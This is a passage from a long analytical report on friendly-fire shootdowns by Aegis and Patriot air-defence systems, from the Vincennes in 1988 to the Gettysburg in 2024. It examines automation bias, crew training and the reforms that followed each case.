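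Rogers and his air adviser, Lustig, trusted people they knew. Lustig told the investigators that "data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people", meaning sailors he had worked with and found reliable. Rogers did not usually read the text display on his console, because he thought his operators were better trained to read it. He also practised "command by negation", in which subordinates go ahead unless the captain objects. Crist thought this made Rogers depend even more on their reports. Patriot's automatic mode works on the same principle, with a computer in place of the subordinates, but the Vincennes could not fire its missiles without the captain's key.

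Crowe defended this kind of trust, writing that nobody in a battle can double-check every piece of data, so a captain has to rely on his team. But he also wanted a senior officer to confirm any report that changed the tactical picture just as the captain was about to fire, such as a report of descending altitude. This would have added little work, because only one of the dozens of reports that morning needed checking, and Lustig could have checked it by looking at the console in front of him.

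The Patriot crews knew little about how their software worked but trusted it because of its reputation. A missile symbol on a screen looks the same whether or not the identification is right, while a colleague who is making a mistake may show signs of it. On the Vincennes, the tactical information coordinator was shouting by the end, and Crist thought the growing hysteria of the reports should have prompted Lustig to check them.

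The crew that shot down the Tornado checked the track by querying it and got no reply. But Patriot's criteria already counted the lack of an IFF response as a sign of a hostile missile. The missing reply may therefore have seemed to the crew to confirm the computer's conclusion while only repeating evidence the computer had already used. An independent check would have needed another source, such as the neighbouring battery or the aircraft's path over the next few seconds.

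This makes it harder to say that the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado showed automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it against other evidence. Little on the crew's own screen contradicted the label. The term fits the Army's doctrine better, because the doctrine encouraged crews to fire before such evidence could arrive.

The F/A-18 shootdown is an even weaker example of blind faith in the computer, because false corroboration and a forgotten setting explain more of it.

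### Hawley's assessment of the Patriot force

Hawley reviewed the shootdowns at the request of Major General Vane. He examined how the Army had used and taught the system, and judged this against published research on how people work with automation.

His main findings were that the Army had trusted the system naively, had not prepared its crews to oversee automated operations, and had not accepted that supervising a machine is a different job from controlling one. The assessment named "automation misuse", meaning unwarranted reliance on automation, as a major contributor to the shootdowns.

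*Patriot Wars*, Hawley's 2017 account, is a case study. It gives no number of crews observed, no comparison group and no rate at which operators accepted wrong classifications. It can show that the conditions for this kind of error existed, but not how much each one contributed. Hawley also knew the outcome before he began, though his 1992 paper partly answers that objection. A technical specialist on the Army's investigating team told him that the paper had "predicted everything that happened to Patriot" in the war. Hawley claims less, writing that specialists in his field can predict the kinds of errors people will make with a system but are very poor at predicting when or how often.

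### Watching a machine that is nearly always right

In a highly automated system, the computer does the work, and the operator sets goals, watches and steps in when something goes wrong. Engineers call this supervisory control, and Hawley argues that people are very bad at it. Operators have less to do from moment to moment but more indicators to watch, and staying alert for an event that almost never happens is tiring and stressful. Long periods without trouble make them complacent, so they skip checks. When something abnormal does happen, they take longer to notice it and longer to act, because they first have to work out what is going on.

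Experience does not correct this, because operators see too few errors to learn much from them. If a computer mislabels a share e of friendly aircraft, the chance that an operator sees no error among n of them is (1 − e)^n. With an error rate of 3 in 1,000, the chance of seeing no error among 1,000 aircraft is about 5 percent. A crew that has watched 1,000 friendly aircraft without seeing a mislabel can therefore rule out, with 95 percent confidence, only error rates above about 3 in 1,000.

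By the earlier table's method, however, only about 7 percent of the missile labels over Iraq would have been correct at that rate. A crew that has watched a thousand friendly aircraft pass with the right label still has almost no evidence about whether to believe the next missile symbol. Crews can judge that only from a deliberate search for errors, in tests or in other units' records.

Cars provide more recent evidence. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), published by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), compares several automated systems, including Tesla's Autopilot, which steers the car and controls its speed but requires the driver to stay attentive. In 2016 Tesla's president tested it and wrote that he had driven past his exits because he was absorbed in emails and calls. US road-safety regulators later identified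 at least 13 fatal crashes in which drivers' foreseeable misuse of Autopilot had apparently played a part.

Another study cited in the CSET paper found that drivers who first used a more capable automated system carried their trust over to other systems, including ones that might be less capable. Something similar may have happened with Patriot, whose crews and commanders gained confidence from its use against Scuds in 1991 and then relied on it to tell missiles from friendly aircraft. The comparison is loose, though, because a Patriot crew on duty is at its consoles only to watch the sky.

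Inattention also doesn't explain the Tornado shootdown well, because the Patriot crew noticed the symbol and queried the track. They had trouble going from watching the computer to questioning it in about a minute, and this difficulty is the part of Hawley's argument that best fits the case.

### Skills that the crews never acquired

People who rarely make a decision tend to become worse at making it. The best-known example is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. After its speed readings became inconsistent and the autopilot switched itself off, the pilots put the aircraft into a stall and did not recognise it despite the system's warnings. The CSET report notes that automation has made flying much safer while giving pilots fewer chances to handle a difficult aircraft themselves. Loss of skill was only part of the cause. According to the report, the design of the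 displays also contributed, because they produced so many alerts that the pilots could hardly tell what was happening.

The problem for Patriot crews was probably more that they had never learned to judge missile tracks than that they had lost the skill. Since 1991 they had engaged ballistic missiles in automatic mode, watching while the computer judged the tracks. Hawley adds that the Army's normal personnel practices move soldiers out of hands-on air battle jobs before they become proficient.

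He calls it a myth that more automation reduces the need for expertise. An operator who has to decide when the computer is wrong needs to know how it reaches its answers, which is harder to learn than the steps for firing. Simulators are the usual solution, but the situations that most need a human decision are also the hardest to simulate, as Patriot's false tracks had shown.

Training by drill made matters worse. Hawley argues that operators who learn only a fixed sequence of steps become "brittle" like the software, and fail in cases that neither was prepared for. His best evidence comes from after the war, when the Army changed its training but crews in operational tests of new Patriot software still made errors like those of 2003, especially when the test departed from its script. This is one observer's report without figures, but it fits his explanation.

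The Navy had a similar gap in its training. Fogarty recommended that live missile exercises include some target drones that flew like airliners and used airliner transponder codes, close to simulated hostile targets, which suggests that ships' crews did not already practise this. Crews in both services had learned to engage targets quickly but had little practice in deciding that an aircraft was not a target.

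### Experiments on following advice

Researchers divide automation bias into errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the machine gave no alert, and errors of commission, in which a person acts on the machine's wrong advice. If the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado showed automation bias, it made an error of commission. The opposite fault, algorithm aversion, is rejecting a machine's good advice in favour of one's own judgement.

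Experiments with soldiers are scarce, and much of the earlier evidence comes from civilians. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries and gave them a simple aircraft identification task. People who knew a little about artificial intelligence (AI) were more likely to rely on it too much than people who knew either less or more.

In May 2025 a team including the same two researchers gave the task to future officers. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, compared 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point with 702 people from the earlier survey who were aged 25 or under and had attended university. The experiment had four steps:

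1. Participants learned to tell their own country's aircraft from an enemy's by the taper of the wing, the shape of the wing tip and the shape of the tail. They then did five practice rounds with no time limit.
2. In ten further rounds they had 7 or 10 seconds to identify an aircraft, with some features partly or fully hidden.
3. In most rounds they then received advice, which came either from an AI algorithm or from a human analyst. The researchers described the adviser either as extensively tested or as still being tested.
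4. Participants could keep their first answer or change it.

The researchers varied at random whether the advice was right. They measured how often people changed their answer after receiving it.

| Description of the adviser | Cadets who changed their answer | Public who changed their answer |
|---|---|---|
| AI algorithm | 6.5% | 12.1% |
| Human analyst | 6.1% | 11.1% |
| Extensively tested | 8.5% | 11.7% |
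| Still being tested | 4.6% | 11.4% |

Cadets changed their answers about half as often as the public did. The paper's summary tables give higher rates for both groups, 14 percent for cadets and 23 percent for the public. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the aircraft against a guide, the public followed wrong AI advice in 9 percent of 1,592 trials. The researchers concluded that cadets were less prone to such errors and trusted decision aids more appropriately.

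Neither group showed a statistically significant difference in how it treated the AI and the human analyst. If people give about the same weight to advice from either source, Lustig's trust in his petty officers on the Vincennes and the Patriot crews' trust in their computer may come from the same habit. The experiment cannot establish this, because its advisers were one-line descriptions rather than longtime colleagues or a weapon with a combat record.

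Cadets changed their answers almost twice as often when they were told that the adviser had been extensively tested, and the researchers took this as a sign of well-judged trust. Trusting tested systems more is sensible outside the laboratory, where they usually work better. In the experiment, though, the advice was equally likely to be wrong under either description, so the description gave cadets no information about its accuracy. Patriot crews were in much the same position when they relied on the system's success in 1991.

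Several other differences make the gap between cadets and civilians hard to interpret. The cadets identified 77 percent of aircraft correctly in the practice rounds, compared with 52 percent for the civilians, which is barely better than guessing. A person who is guessing loses nothing by taking advice, so the cadets may have changed their minds less because they were better at the task, regardless of their views on AI. The cadets also took part three years after the civilians, and fewer than half of those invited completed the survey.

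If skill at the task is the real explanation, the result supports Hawley's case for expertise, because operators who can judge a track themselves can compare the computer's answer with their own.

The experiment's time limit was realistic, since Hawley put the decision time for the Tornado at less than ten seconds, but its error rate was not. About half the advice was wrong, whereas Patriot mislabelled a very small share of aircraft. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people make significantly more automation-bias errors with a constantly accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varies. The West Point results are therefore weak evidence of how the same cadets would behave after a year with a system they had never seen make a mistake.

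### The Army's practice and the Navy's

The CSET report compares how the two services used similar technology. According to the report, both Aegis and Patriot can assign identities automatically, recommend targets for a person to engage, or fire without an order unless a person stops them. The services chose different settings.

| | Navy, with Aegis | Army, with Patriot |
|---|---|---|
| Identification | Several trained officers and sailors take part, and can do it by hand even when the system is in an autonomous mode | The computer can do it, and operators had learned to accept the result |
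| Engagement | Policy prefers human decisions | Guidance of 2002 made automatic engagement the default |
| Training | Manuals warn that equipment may fail and place responsibility on the crew | Training stressed drills over judgement |

The 2002 guidance reversed the Army's first instruction to Patriot units, which was not to use automatic mode.

Kahn and colleagues at CSET call the Army's approach a bias towards the system and the Navy's a bias towards the human, and conclude that neither removes the risk of accidents. But they misdescribe the Vincennes shootdown, writing that Aegis identified Flight 655 as a civilian aircraft and that the crew did not seem to recognise this. The West Point paper goes further and says the crew rejected the identification, which would make the shootdown an example of algorithm aversion.

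Aegis did not identify the aircraft as an airliner, because it could not tell one type of aircraft from another. It recorded a climb and a Mode 3 reply, but a military aircraft could have produced either. The crew did not consider the recorded altitude and reject it, because Lustig never looked at it. The crew did not distrust their equipment, and one of their worst errors came from relying on a panel that showed a Mode 2 reply from another aircraft.

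The evidence for the Navy's scepticism is also too late to show what the Vincennes crew had been taught, because the training manual that the CSET paper quotes dates from 1991, three years after the shootdown. The manual warns sailors that IFF equipment may be faulty and advises them to send aircraft to look at an unknown contact. If time is short and no correct reply arrives, however, it tells them to assume that the contact is an enemy. A crew that followed this advice on 3 July 1988 would probably still have fired on Flight 655, despite the warning about faulty equipment.

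The Navy and the Army had comparable settings available and chose to use them differently, which shows that the way operators use automation is partly a matter of policy. The comparison cannot show which service had the safer approach, because it covers one Navy accident and a few Army ones, 15 years apart, and the ships and batteries faced different threats and amounts of friendly traffic.

### More control, better crews or better machines

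Writers who agree on much of this evidence disagree about what to do. One view is that people need more real control over each decision to fire. In *Meaning-less Human Control*, Bode and Watts (2021) studied 28 air-defence systems from around the world and four cases in which such systems shot down airliners or friendly aircraft, including the Vincennes and Patriot cases. They argue that automation has made human control "meaningless" because operators cannot deliberate as fast as the systems work, and because years of handing tasks to machines have left them with less and less to decide. They think this has quietly become the accepted standard, even as governments at the United Nations debate rules for autonomous weapons.

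Bode and Watts set three conditions for meaningful control. The operator must understand how the system selects targets, including its known weaknesses, must understand the situation, and must be able to scrutinise the machine's decision instead of over-trusting it. They want these conditions written into international law.

The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado met none of these conditions fully. Nobody had told the Patriot units about the known classification errors, the battery lacked a view of the wider air picture, and the crew had about a minute to decide under a doctrine that discouraged doubt. The conditions also apply surprisingly well to the Vincennes, where people made every decision. The ship's identification supervisor did not keep his IFF panel pointed at the right aircraft, and the captain did not know that the aircraft was climbing. This weakens the argument that automation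 eroded human control, but strengthens the argument that having a person make the decision is not enough.

Ballistic missiles are the hardest problem for this proposal. In the earlier calculation, a crew had about 15 seconds for all its decisions, too little time to examine the computer's reasoning. Taken literally, the third condition would rule out the defence that most people agree Patriot must provide. A law could allow automatic fire against ballistic missiles alone, but that exception would still depend on classifying targets correctly.

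Adding a human step can also fail. Breaking Defense, a defence news site, points out that the F/A-18 was shot down after the Army had introduced measures meant to put people firmly in control. *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, published by Perry World House, a policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, argues more generally that keeping a person in the process guarantees little, because systems that reduce people's mental work also tempt them to hand over their judgement.

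A second view emphasises the people. Hawley wants crews to build trust in a system gradually, through experience, and to learn when it needs checking. He also wants the Army to train them on difficult cases and keep them in the job long enough to become expert. He cites air traffic control, nuclear submarines and aircraft carrier flight decks as organisations that stay reliable in dangerous work because their members remain wary. He says some of these organisations had to develop a culture at odds with the larger organisation around them, and he doubts that the Army's Patriot units have done so.

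Hawley is not confident that training can solve the problem, though. After 35 years with Patriot, he wrote that he no longer knew what "adequately trained" meant for people supervising such a system, and that it may be unreasonable to expect them to supervise complex automation reliably. He describes current systems as being in a "dangerous middle ground", too unreliable to leave alone and too automated for people to control well. Bode and Watts likewise call stringent training necessary but "not a panacea". They and Hawley differ mainly over whether to limit such weapons by law or use them more carefully.

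A third group finds the cause in the machine and the way governments buy it. *Machine Failing* faults the way the Army and its contractors developed Patriot, and also describes an earlier failure. When a battery ran for a long time without a restart, its computer tracked missiles less precisely. Specialists knew about the fault and had written a correction, but gave it low priority because they did not expect crews to leave the system running that long. Training in judgement would not have helped the operators, because they could not see the fault.

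The US advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation takes the same position on newer weapons in *Hands on the Trigger* (2026). It describes brittleness and opacity as problems of design, not of operators, and argues that the conditions for human oversight are largely fixed once a system is in service. The group therefore wants an independent record of where a system can be trusted before the Pentagon awards a contract. Hawley agrees at least in part, since he wants developers to test prototypes with expert operators while they can still change the design.

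The usual objection to relying on better machines is that people check them less. Lyell and Coiera's finding supports it, but the objection holds only if the loss of checking outweighs the gain in accuracy. The number of wrong engagements depends on both:

wrong engagements = false labels × share of false labels that the crew fails to reject

As a rough illustration, if crews fired on two of the 200 false tracks in the earlier figure, which is based on Riggs's reporting, they rejected 99 percent. A computer that made a tenth as many errors would have produced 20 false tracks. Crews would still have fired on two if they had rejected 90 percent of those, and on four if greater confidence in the computer had cut the rejection rate to 80 percent.

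Crews may have rejected many of those tracks only because the war had not begun and they had no permission to fire. But if the figure of 200 is close, Patriot crews were far less passive than some accounts describe, and Hawley overstated the problem when he remarked that a poorly trained crew makes a system fully automatic. The two shootdowns would then be the rare cases in which a false label looked convincing and nothing else in the control station contradicted it. In that case, a better machine would help most if it came with an independent source of evidence. Research by Romeo and Conti (2025), cited by Kahn and colleagues, similarly suggests that the most effective designs prompt people to verify the machine's answer themselves, while explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust.

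## What was changed, and later friendly-fire cases

Public documents describe in detail what investigators asked the Navy and the Army to fix after the 1988 and 2003 shootdowns, but give much less detail about which changes the services made and whether those changes worked. In December 2024 an Aegis cruiser shot down a US Navy jet because of failures that the Navy's 1988 requests had hardly covered.

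### The Navy's list after the Vincennes

On 19 August 1988 Carlucci sent Fogarty's recommendations to the Navy for action, as Crist and Crowe had modified them. The main ones in the US Department of Defense report were:

| Fault on 3 July 1988 | Change requested |
|---|---|
| The large screens did not show altitude | An option to show it; Crowe also wanted the words "ascending" or "descending" |
| The IFF panel stayed pointed at the airfield | A mode in which the range gate follows the hooked track, and advice to all Aegis crews on the panel's settings |
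| The air adviser was also the main voice on the radio, and the air-defence coordinator was inexperienced | A stronger coordinator's post, and no radio duty for the adviser |
| Busy voice circuits became hard to hear | A search for the cause, and a warning to other ships if necessary |
| Stress may have distorted what operators reported | A study of stress, including whether to select crews by psychological profile |
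| Crews had little practice in recognising airliners | Fleet-wide identification rules for crowded airspace, and a fuller briefing for ships entering the Gulf |

Crowe's version of the change to the altitude display was better than Fogarty's, because the word "ascending" beside the airliner's symbol would have contradicted the shouted reports that it was descending, without anyone having to compare two readings.

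If the range gate had been tied to the hooked track, the Mode 2 reply from the airfield would not have been linked to Flight 655. By Crowe's reasoning, though, Rogers would have faced an unidentified aircraft and still treated it as hostile, so this change alone might not have saved the airliner.

Fogarty addressed his two recommendations on the watch organization only to the captain of the Vincennes. He did not ask other Aegis ships whether they had arranged their teams the same way.

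Crist rejected two of Fogarty's proposals. The first was a new radio warning that would begin with the aircraft's transponder code, position, altitude, course and speed, so that a pilot could tell it was meant for him. Crist thought the task force's own revised warning was adequate. The second was a message telling Iran that US ships would presume an aircraft harmless only above 25,000 feet. Crist preferred to work through ICAO. Flight 655 had reached little more than half that height when the missiles struck, so an airliner following the rule would have had to keep climbing over land before crossing the Gulf.

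The investigation papers end with these requests and do not record any later test of the displays, the IFF panel or the reorganized watch.

### TADMUS

Crist also proposed a programme that would use battle simulations to measure how stress and peak overload affect crews. In 1990 the Navy began such research under the name Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS). Cannon-Bowers and Salas (1998) collected much of the work in *Making Decisions Under Stress*.

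Morrison, Kelly, Moore and Hutchins, who worked on the displays, write in that book that they first watched experienced officers handle simulated air threats. The officers forgot earlier data about a track, attached events to the wrong track and sometimes kept a first impression after the evidence had changed. All three errors resemble what witnesses and tapes suggest happened aboard the Vincennes.

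The researchers then built a prototype decision-support display. One part plotted each track's altitude against its distance from the ship, so that a climb appeared as a rising line. Another listed the evidence for and against a proposed identification. The researchers tested the prototype with pairs of officers, who played the captain and the tactical action officer in simulated scenarios, some with the prototype and some with only the usual displays. With the prototype, the officers were more likely to take defensive action in time and asked fewer questions to clarify what a track was doing.

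The result is encouraging because a listener who can see that an aircraft is climbing depends less on a voice circuit. But the test involved only a small number of pairs, and the team that designed the display also evaluated it. Quicker defensive action would have helped the USS Stark in 1987, whereas the Vincennes crew needed to recognise that no defence was necessary.

Other TADMUS researchers worked on training. Entin and Serfaty (1999), in *Adaptive Team Coordination*, trained teams of naval officers to notice signs of stress in one another and to pass on information before a colleague had to ask for it. In one version of the training, the leader also gave the team regular short summaries of the situation. In simulated air-defence scenarios, the trained teams improved and outperformed a control group.

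This training would have suited the Vincennes team, where one officer suggested once that the aircraft might be commercial and nobody followed it up. If the leader had regularly summarised the air picture, that officer might have repeated his doubt. But the leader might also have repeated the F-14 label and made it sound more certain, so the summaries help only if colleagues feel free to correct them. A gain in a simulator shortly after a course does not show that the habit will last through months at sea and changes of crew.

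Both branches of the research mainly addressed overload, by helping officers use data that their ship already had. A display that lists evidence for and against a friendly identification will mislead users who do not know that the IFF equipment has failed, because it will list the missing reply as evidence that the aircraft is not friendly.

### Patriot in later tests

The Army had a different set of problems to fix after 2003, and Pentagon testers later reported on several of them.

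| Fault in 2003 | Response | What later evidence shows |
|---|---|---|
| The computer mislabelled friendly aircraft | Software improvements that the Army announced in 2004 | Public test reports give no rate of mislabelling |
| Crews had learned drills rather than judgement | Changes in Army training | Testers found training inadequate in three successive user tests |
| Batteries could not see the wider air picture | Better links between air-defence systems | Testers were still asking for large joint exercises in 2013 |
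| Automatic fire left crews little control | The wartime standby order, and advice from the Defense Science Board to give operators more control | The public test reports do not cover who may authorise fire, or in which mode |
| The Tornado's transponder did not reply | A new check before take-off | No published result |

The best evidence on crews comes from the Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, whose office is independent of the Army's Patriot programme. The office tested new Patriot software with soldiers at White Sands, New Mexico, between May 2012 and January 2013. In its annual report for 2013, the testers wrote that training "remains inadequate to prepare operators for complex Patriot engagements", as they had found in tests of the two preceding versions. Hawley had reported that crews still made errors like those of 2003 in such tests. The testers' finding supports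 him, although they did not describe the errors.

The 2013 result looked worse because the Army had moved many of the unit's experienced operators to deploying units before the test, so the soldiers' skills varied widely. Testers asked for more representative units in future, but the transfers also reflected the personnel practices that Hawley had criticised. The Cove advises Australia, which is buying a similarly automated system, to keep its crews in their posts longer.

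The new software performed better than the previous version against some threats and worse against others. The details are secret, and they concern the interception of enemy targets. To learn whether the computer still misidentified friendly jets as missiles, testers would have to include many friendly aircraft in the trials.

The testers' report for 2005, *PATRIOT/Medium Extended Air Defense System Combined Aggregate Program*, recommended simulators that would present a battalion with realistic numbers and types of targets, including friendly aircraft. It also recommended tests during joint and coalition exercises with many types of aircraft, sensors and weapons. All five flight tests it described used missile targets. Eight years later, the recommendation for tests during joint exercises was still listed as open, in almost the same words.

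Two other items on the 2013 list bear on the 2003 cases. Testers wanted a flight test against an anti-radiation missile target to validate the models and simulations, ten years after the computer had mistaken a Tornado for such a missile. They also wanted unannounced target launches within a long window. A crew that knows roughly when a missile will appear is not practising the long wait that Patriot crews had in Iraq.

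The Army had met 14 of the testers' previous 21 recommendations. Those still open included some that dealt with the conditions most like those in Iraq in 2003.

Progress on communications is also hard to measure. In her Army staff college thesis, *Army Air and Missile Defense*, Major Colleen Shepherd (2020) argued that each service still had its own air-defence systems, which could not pass data across the whole force. The Army's answer is the Integrated Battle Command System, a network that connects radars and launchers so that a crew no longer depends on its own battery's radar. Shepherd thought the existing approach could work but that future wars would need more joint systems. She worked from published documents and did not test the network.

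According to The Cove, the procedures that ZG710's crew followed did not include interrogating the Tornado's transponder and checking its reply, and Britain required a change to the pre-take-off checks almost immediately, in 2003. The new check can reveal a fault that exists on the ground but not a power supply that fails during the flight, so it may not have saved Main and Williams.

### IFF Mode 5

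The US and its NATO allies have replaced Mode 4 with Mode 5, which has stronger encryption and a signal designed to work better when many radars are sending queries at once. One form of Mode 5 can also transmit the aircraft's position. These changes address Mode 4's jammed transponders and poor performance in crowded airspace.

Switching to Mode 5 would not fix several of the faults from 2003. Neither a Mode 4 nor a Mode 5 transponder can reply without power, and a battery still has to load the right codes. The testers' 2005 and 2013 reports on Patriot do not mention Mode 5, so they do not show how much it helps Patriot crews. Sailors on the Gettysburg reported faulty display of Mode 5 replies, among other problems.

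### Directive 3000.09

The Pentagon's general rule for weapons that can select and attack targets is Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, first issued in November 2012 and reissued in January 2023. It requires that these weapons allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

The directive asks for interfaces that trained operators can readily understand, that show the system's status, and that give clear procedures for switching functions on and off. The tactical director in the F/A-18 shootdown needed to know this status, since he ordered launchers to be ready without knowing or remembering that the batteries were in automatic mode. The directive also makes the military services responsible for training operators and commanders to understand what a system's autonomy can and cannot do in realistic conditions. Patriot crews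 in 2003 did not understand this.

The directive's definition of a system failure covers much of what happened in the Vincennes and Patriot cases, including human error, breakdowns between people and machines, and degraded communications. The directive does not name these cases.

The directive has two limits as a safeguard against another such case. It requires senior officials to approve some autonomous weapons, but exempts systems that people supervise and that defend bases or crewed vehicles and ships against saturation or time-critical attacks. The automatic modes of Patriot and Aegis broadly fit that description. The directive also sets no standard for how often a crew must catch a wrong identification. The first version appeared while Patriot's user test at White Sands was still under way, and the testers found the training inadequate.

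### USS Gettysburg, December 2024

The Gettysburg, a cruiser of the same class as the Vincennes, was in charge of air defence for the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman's strike group, which was fighting the Houthis, an Iran-backed movement in Yemen. Early on 22 December 2024, she fired at two of the carrier's F/A-18F jets as they came in to land. The first missile destroyed one jet after its two crew members had ejected, and rescuers recovered both of them. The second missile passed one or two plane-lengths behind the other jet.

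The Navy published its 152-page investigation a year later, with many conclusions blacked out. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) and The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* describe the sequence:

1. The Gettysburg took no part in planning that day's strikes on Yemen. The carrier's air wing prepared an air-defence briefing, but the air-defence commander had not fully approved it and not every unit received it.
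2. The Link 16 data link failed for about three hours during the evening.
3. The Houthis answered the strikes with drones and cruise missiles sooner than the ship expected. Commanders reassigned strike jets to defend the group, which surprised the Gettysburg's captain, Justin Hodges. He called his superiors to voice concern.
4. As the jets returned, the watch in the combat information center changed. The Washington Times (2025) reports that the new operators did not know the IFF system was malfunctioning.
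5. The ship's observers believed that all friendly aircraft had landed. The two jets had the label "unknown" instead of "friendly", and the crew took the first for an anti-ship cruise missile.
6. The ship fired at the first jet at 23:25 universal time and at the second about a minute later.

The crew had also reduced the ship's radar coverage while a helicopter landed, and restored it only shortly before firing. The radar plane overhead was having trouble with its radar.

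After the first missile, someone called "Stop shooting at us" on a voice circuit. The battle watch captain gave no order to hold fire for almost five minutes. An order would have had to reach the Gettysburg within about a minute to prevent the second launch, but the ship had also targeted a third jet. According to The War Zone, the crew ignored or did not hear calls to cease fire.

### What the Gettysburg investigators blamed

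Overload was present but was not the main finding. The investigators mentioned distractions among the watch, and the strike group had faced repeated attacks. The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025) reports that officials repeatedly called the incident preventable despite the pressure.

| Possible cause | Evidence in the investigation |
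|---|---|
| Overload | Distraction and a high tempo contributed |
| Trust in the system | "Expectation and false belief" that IFF and Link 16 worked |
| Missing information | No reliable IFF, degraded Link 16, limited radar coverage, and a watch that did not know of the IFF fault |
| Training | Too little practice with the rest of the strike group |

A crew that knew its IFF was faulty would have had reason to treat a silent aircraft as unidentified. The new watch did not know, so it trusted the system and took the silence as evidence that the aircraft was not friendly. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had made the same inference, though in that case the aircraft's transponder had failed.

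The Gettysburg case therefore resembles the Patriot cases of 2003 more than the Vincennes case, even though the Gettysburg was an Aegis ship and her crew decided to fire. The Vincennes crew had correct data but did not use it. On the Gettysburg, sailors reported stale IFF returns, missing Mode 5 returns, and IFF data that did not match the ships' shared radar picture. In 1988 an operator had attached an IFF reply to the wrong track, and matching replies to tracks was still a weak point 36 years later, for different technical reasons.

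The official summary, U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), put training and teamwork first, citing a lack of integrated training, of cohesion in the strike group, and of "forceful backup" aboard the cruiser. Forceful backup is the Navy's term for challenging a colleague or superior who seems to be making a mistake, a habit close to what TADMUS trained. The finding suggests that the habit had not lasted on this ship, or had not reached everyone on watch. It does not prove that the earlier training was useless, because the investigators did not compare crews with and without it.

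The ship had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the strike group. Earlier joint exercises had been rushed, and an official told investigators that the group never had the chance to find out what did not work and try something else.

The Gettysburg investigators blamed Hodges more than Fogarty had blamed Rogers, partly because they used a stricter test. Fogarty judged Rogers by the information he used to make his decision, and found that he had acted prudently. The Gettysburg investigators judged Hodges against "the totality of information available" to him and found his decision wrong. The War Zone quotes them as calling it "neither responsible nor prudent", while Task & Purpose has "reasonable" instead of "responsible". Under this test, Rogers would have been judged more harshly, because his ship's computers held the airliner's true altitude.

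The investigators also wrote that action "at multiple levels" could have prevented the shootdown, and that some earlier decisions had been outside Hodges's control. The Navy relieved him of command in January 2025. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, the fleet commander, wrote that he himself had failed to assess the total risk that had built up in the strike group. In 1988, no senior officer accepted blame of this kind in the published endorsements.

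The Navy's response went beyond fixing one ship. At a press conference in December 2025, one officer said that the IFF software fault existed across the Navy's surface ships, that the service was still working through such faults, and that it had introduced 15 training initiatives. Another said that it had spent over $55 million on correcting Aegis deficiencies since the shootdown. The officers gave no test results. Software corrections should make the IFF picture more reliable, but the watch also needs to know immediately when the equipment fails. A warning on the display or a fixed item in the handover between watches would address that more directly.

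### Losses in 2026

On 2 March 2026, during Operation Epic Fury, the US war with Iran, three US F-15E fighters went down over Kuwait. All six crew members ejected and survived. In its first statement, reproduced in Ada Derana's *Three US fighter jets went down in Kuwait due to friendly fire* (2026), US Central Command blamed Kuwaiti air defences and mentioned attacks by Iranian aircraft, missiles and drones at the time.

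That wording suggested ground-based missiles, and Kuwait does operate Patriot. But NDTV's *US F-15 Fighters Shot Down By Kuwaiti F-18 That Launched 3 Missiles* relayed a Wall Street Journal report in which a US official attributed the loss to a Kuwaiti F/A-18 pilot who had launched three missiles. CBS News' later *Pilot of fighter jet downed over Iran was previously shot down* (2026) still called it Kuwaiti friendly fire, and Valduga (2026), in *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo*, reported that the US Congressional Research Service had listed the three jets as friendly-fire losses.

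If the Wall Street Journal's source was right, the case is not evidence about how Patriot or Aegis performs, though it may have involved some of the same problems. Iranian drones were entering Kuwaiti airspace, and one had killed six American soldiers the day before, so Kuwaiti forces had reason to expect an attack. A former fighter pilot quoted by NDTV found the mistake perplexing. He said pilots on air defence first interrogate an aircraft's transponder, and that an F-15E that is not manoeuvring aggressively does not look like an Iranian attacker. It was unclear whether the F-15Es' IFF was on. None of these accounts includes an investigator's finding on overload, trust, missing information or training.

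The next loss, a US F-16 that went down near Iran on 4 December 2026, also seems to have been caused by another aircraft. *Friendly Fire Believed Responsible for Downed F-16 Near Iran* (Gordon, 2026) reported that another American fighter was believed to have hit it. A fighter pilot has fewer people to consult than a ship's crew and may be able to see the target, so lessons from a cruiser or a battery do not easily apply to fighters. The initial account did not explain the misidentification.

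Neither 2026 case shows a Patriot battery repeating the errors of 2003, but that is only weak evidence that the Army's reforms worked. Patriot shot down two friendly aircraft in about 41,000 flights over Iraq. If nothing had improved, a second campaign of the same size and kind would still have about a 14 percent chance of passing without a Patriot fratricide. That chance would fall to 5 percent over about 61,000 flights in airspace as crowded with batteries. Tests that put large numbers of friendly aircraft in front of Patriot crews could provide better evidence sooner, and the Pentagon's testers had been asking for them since 2005.
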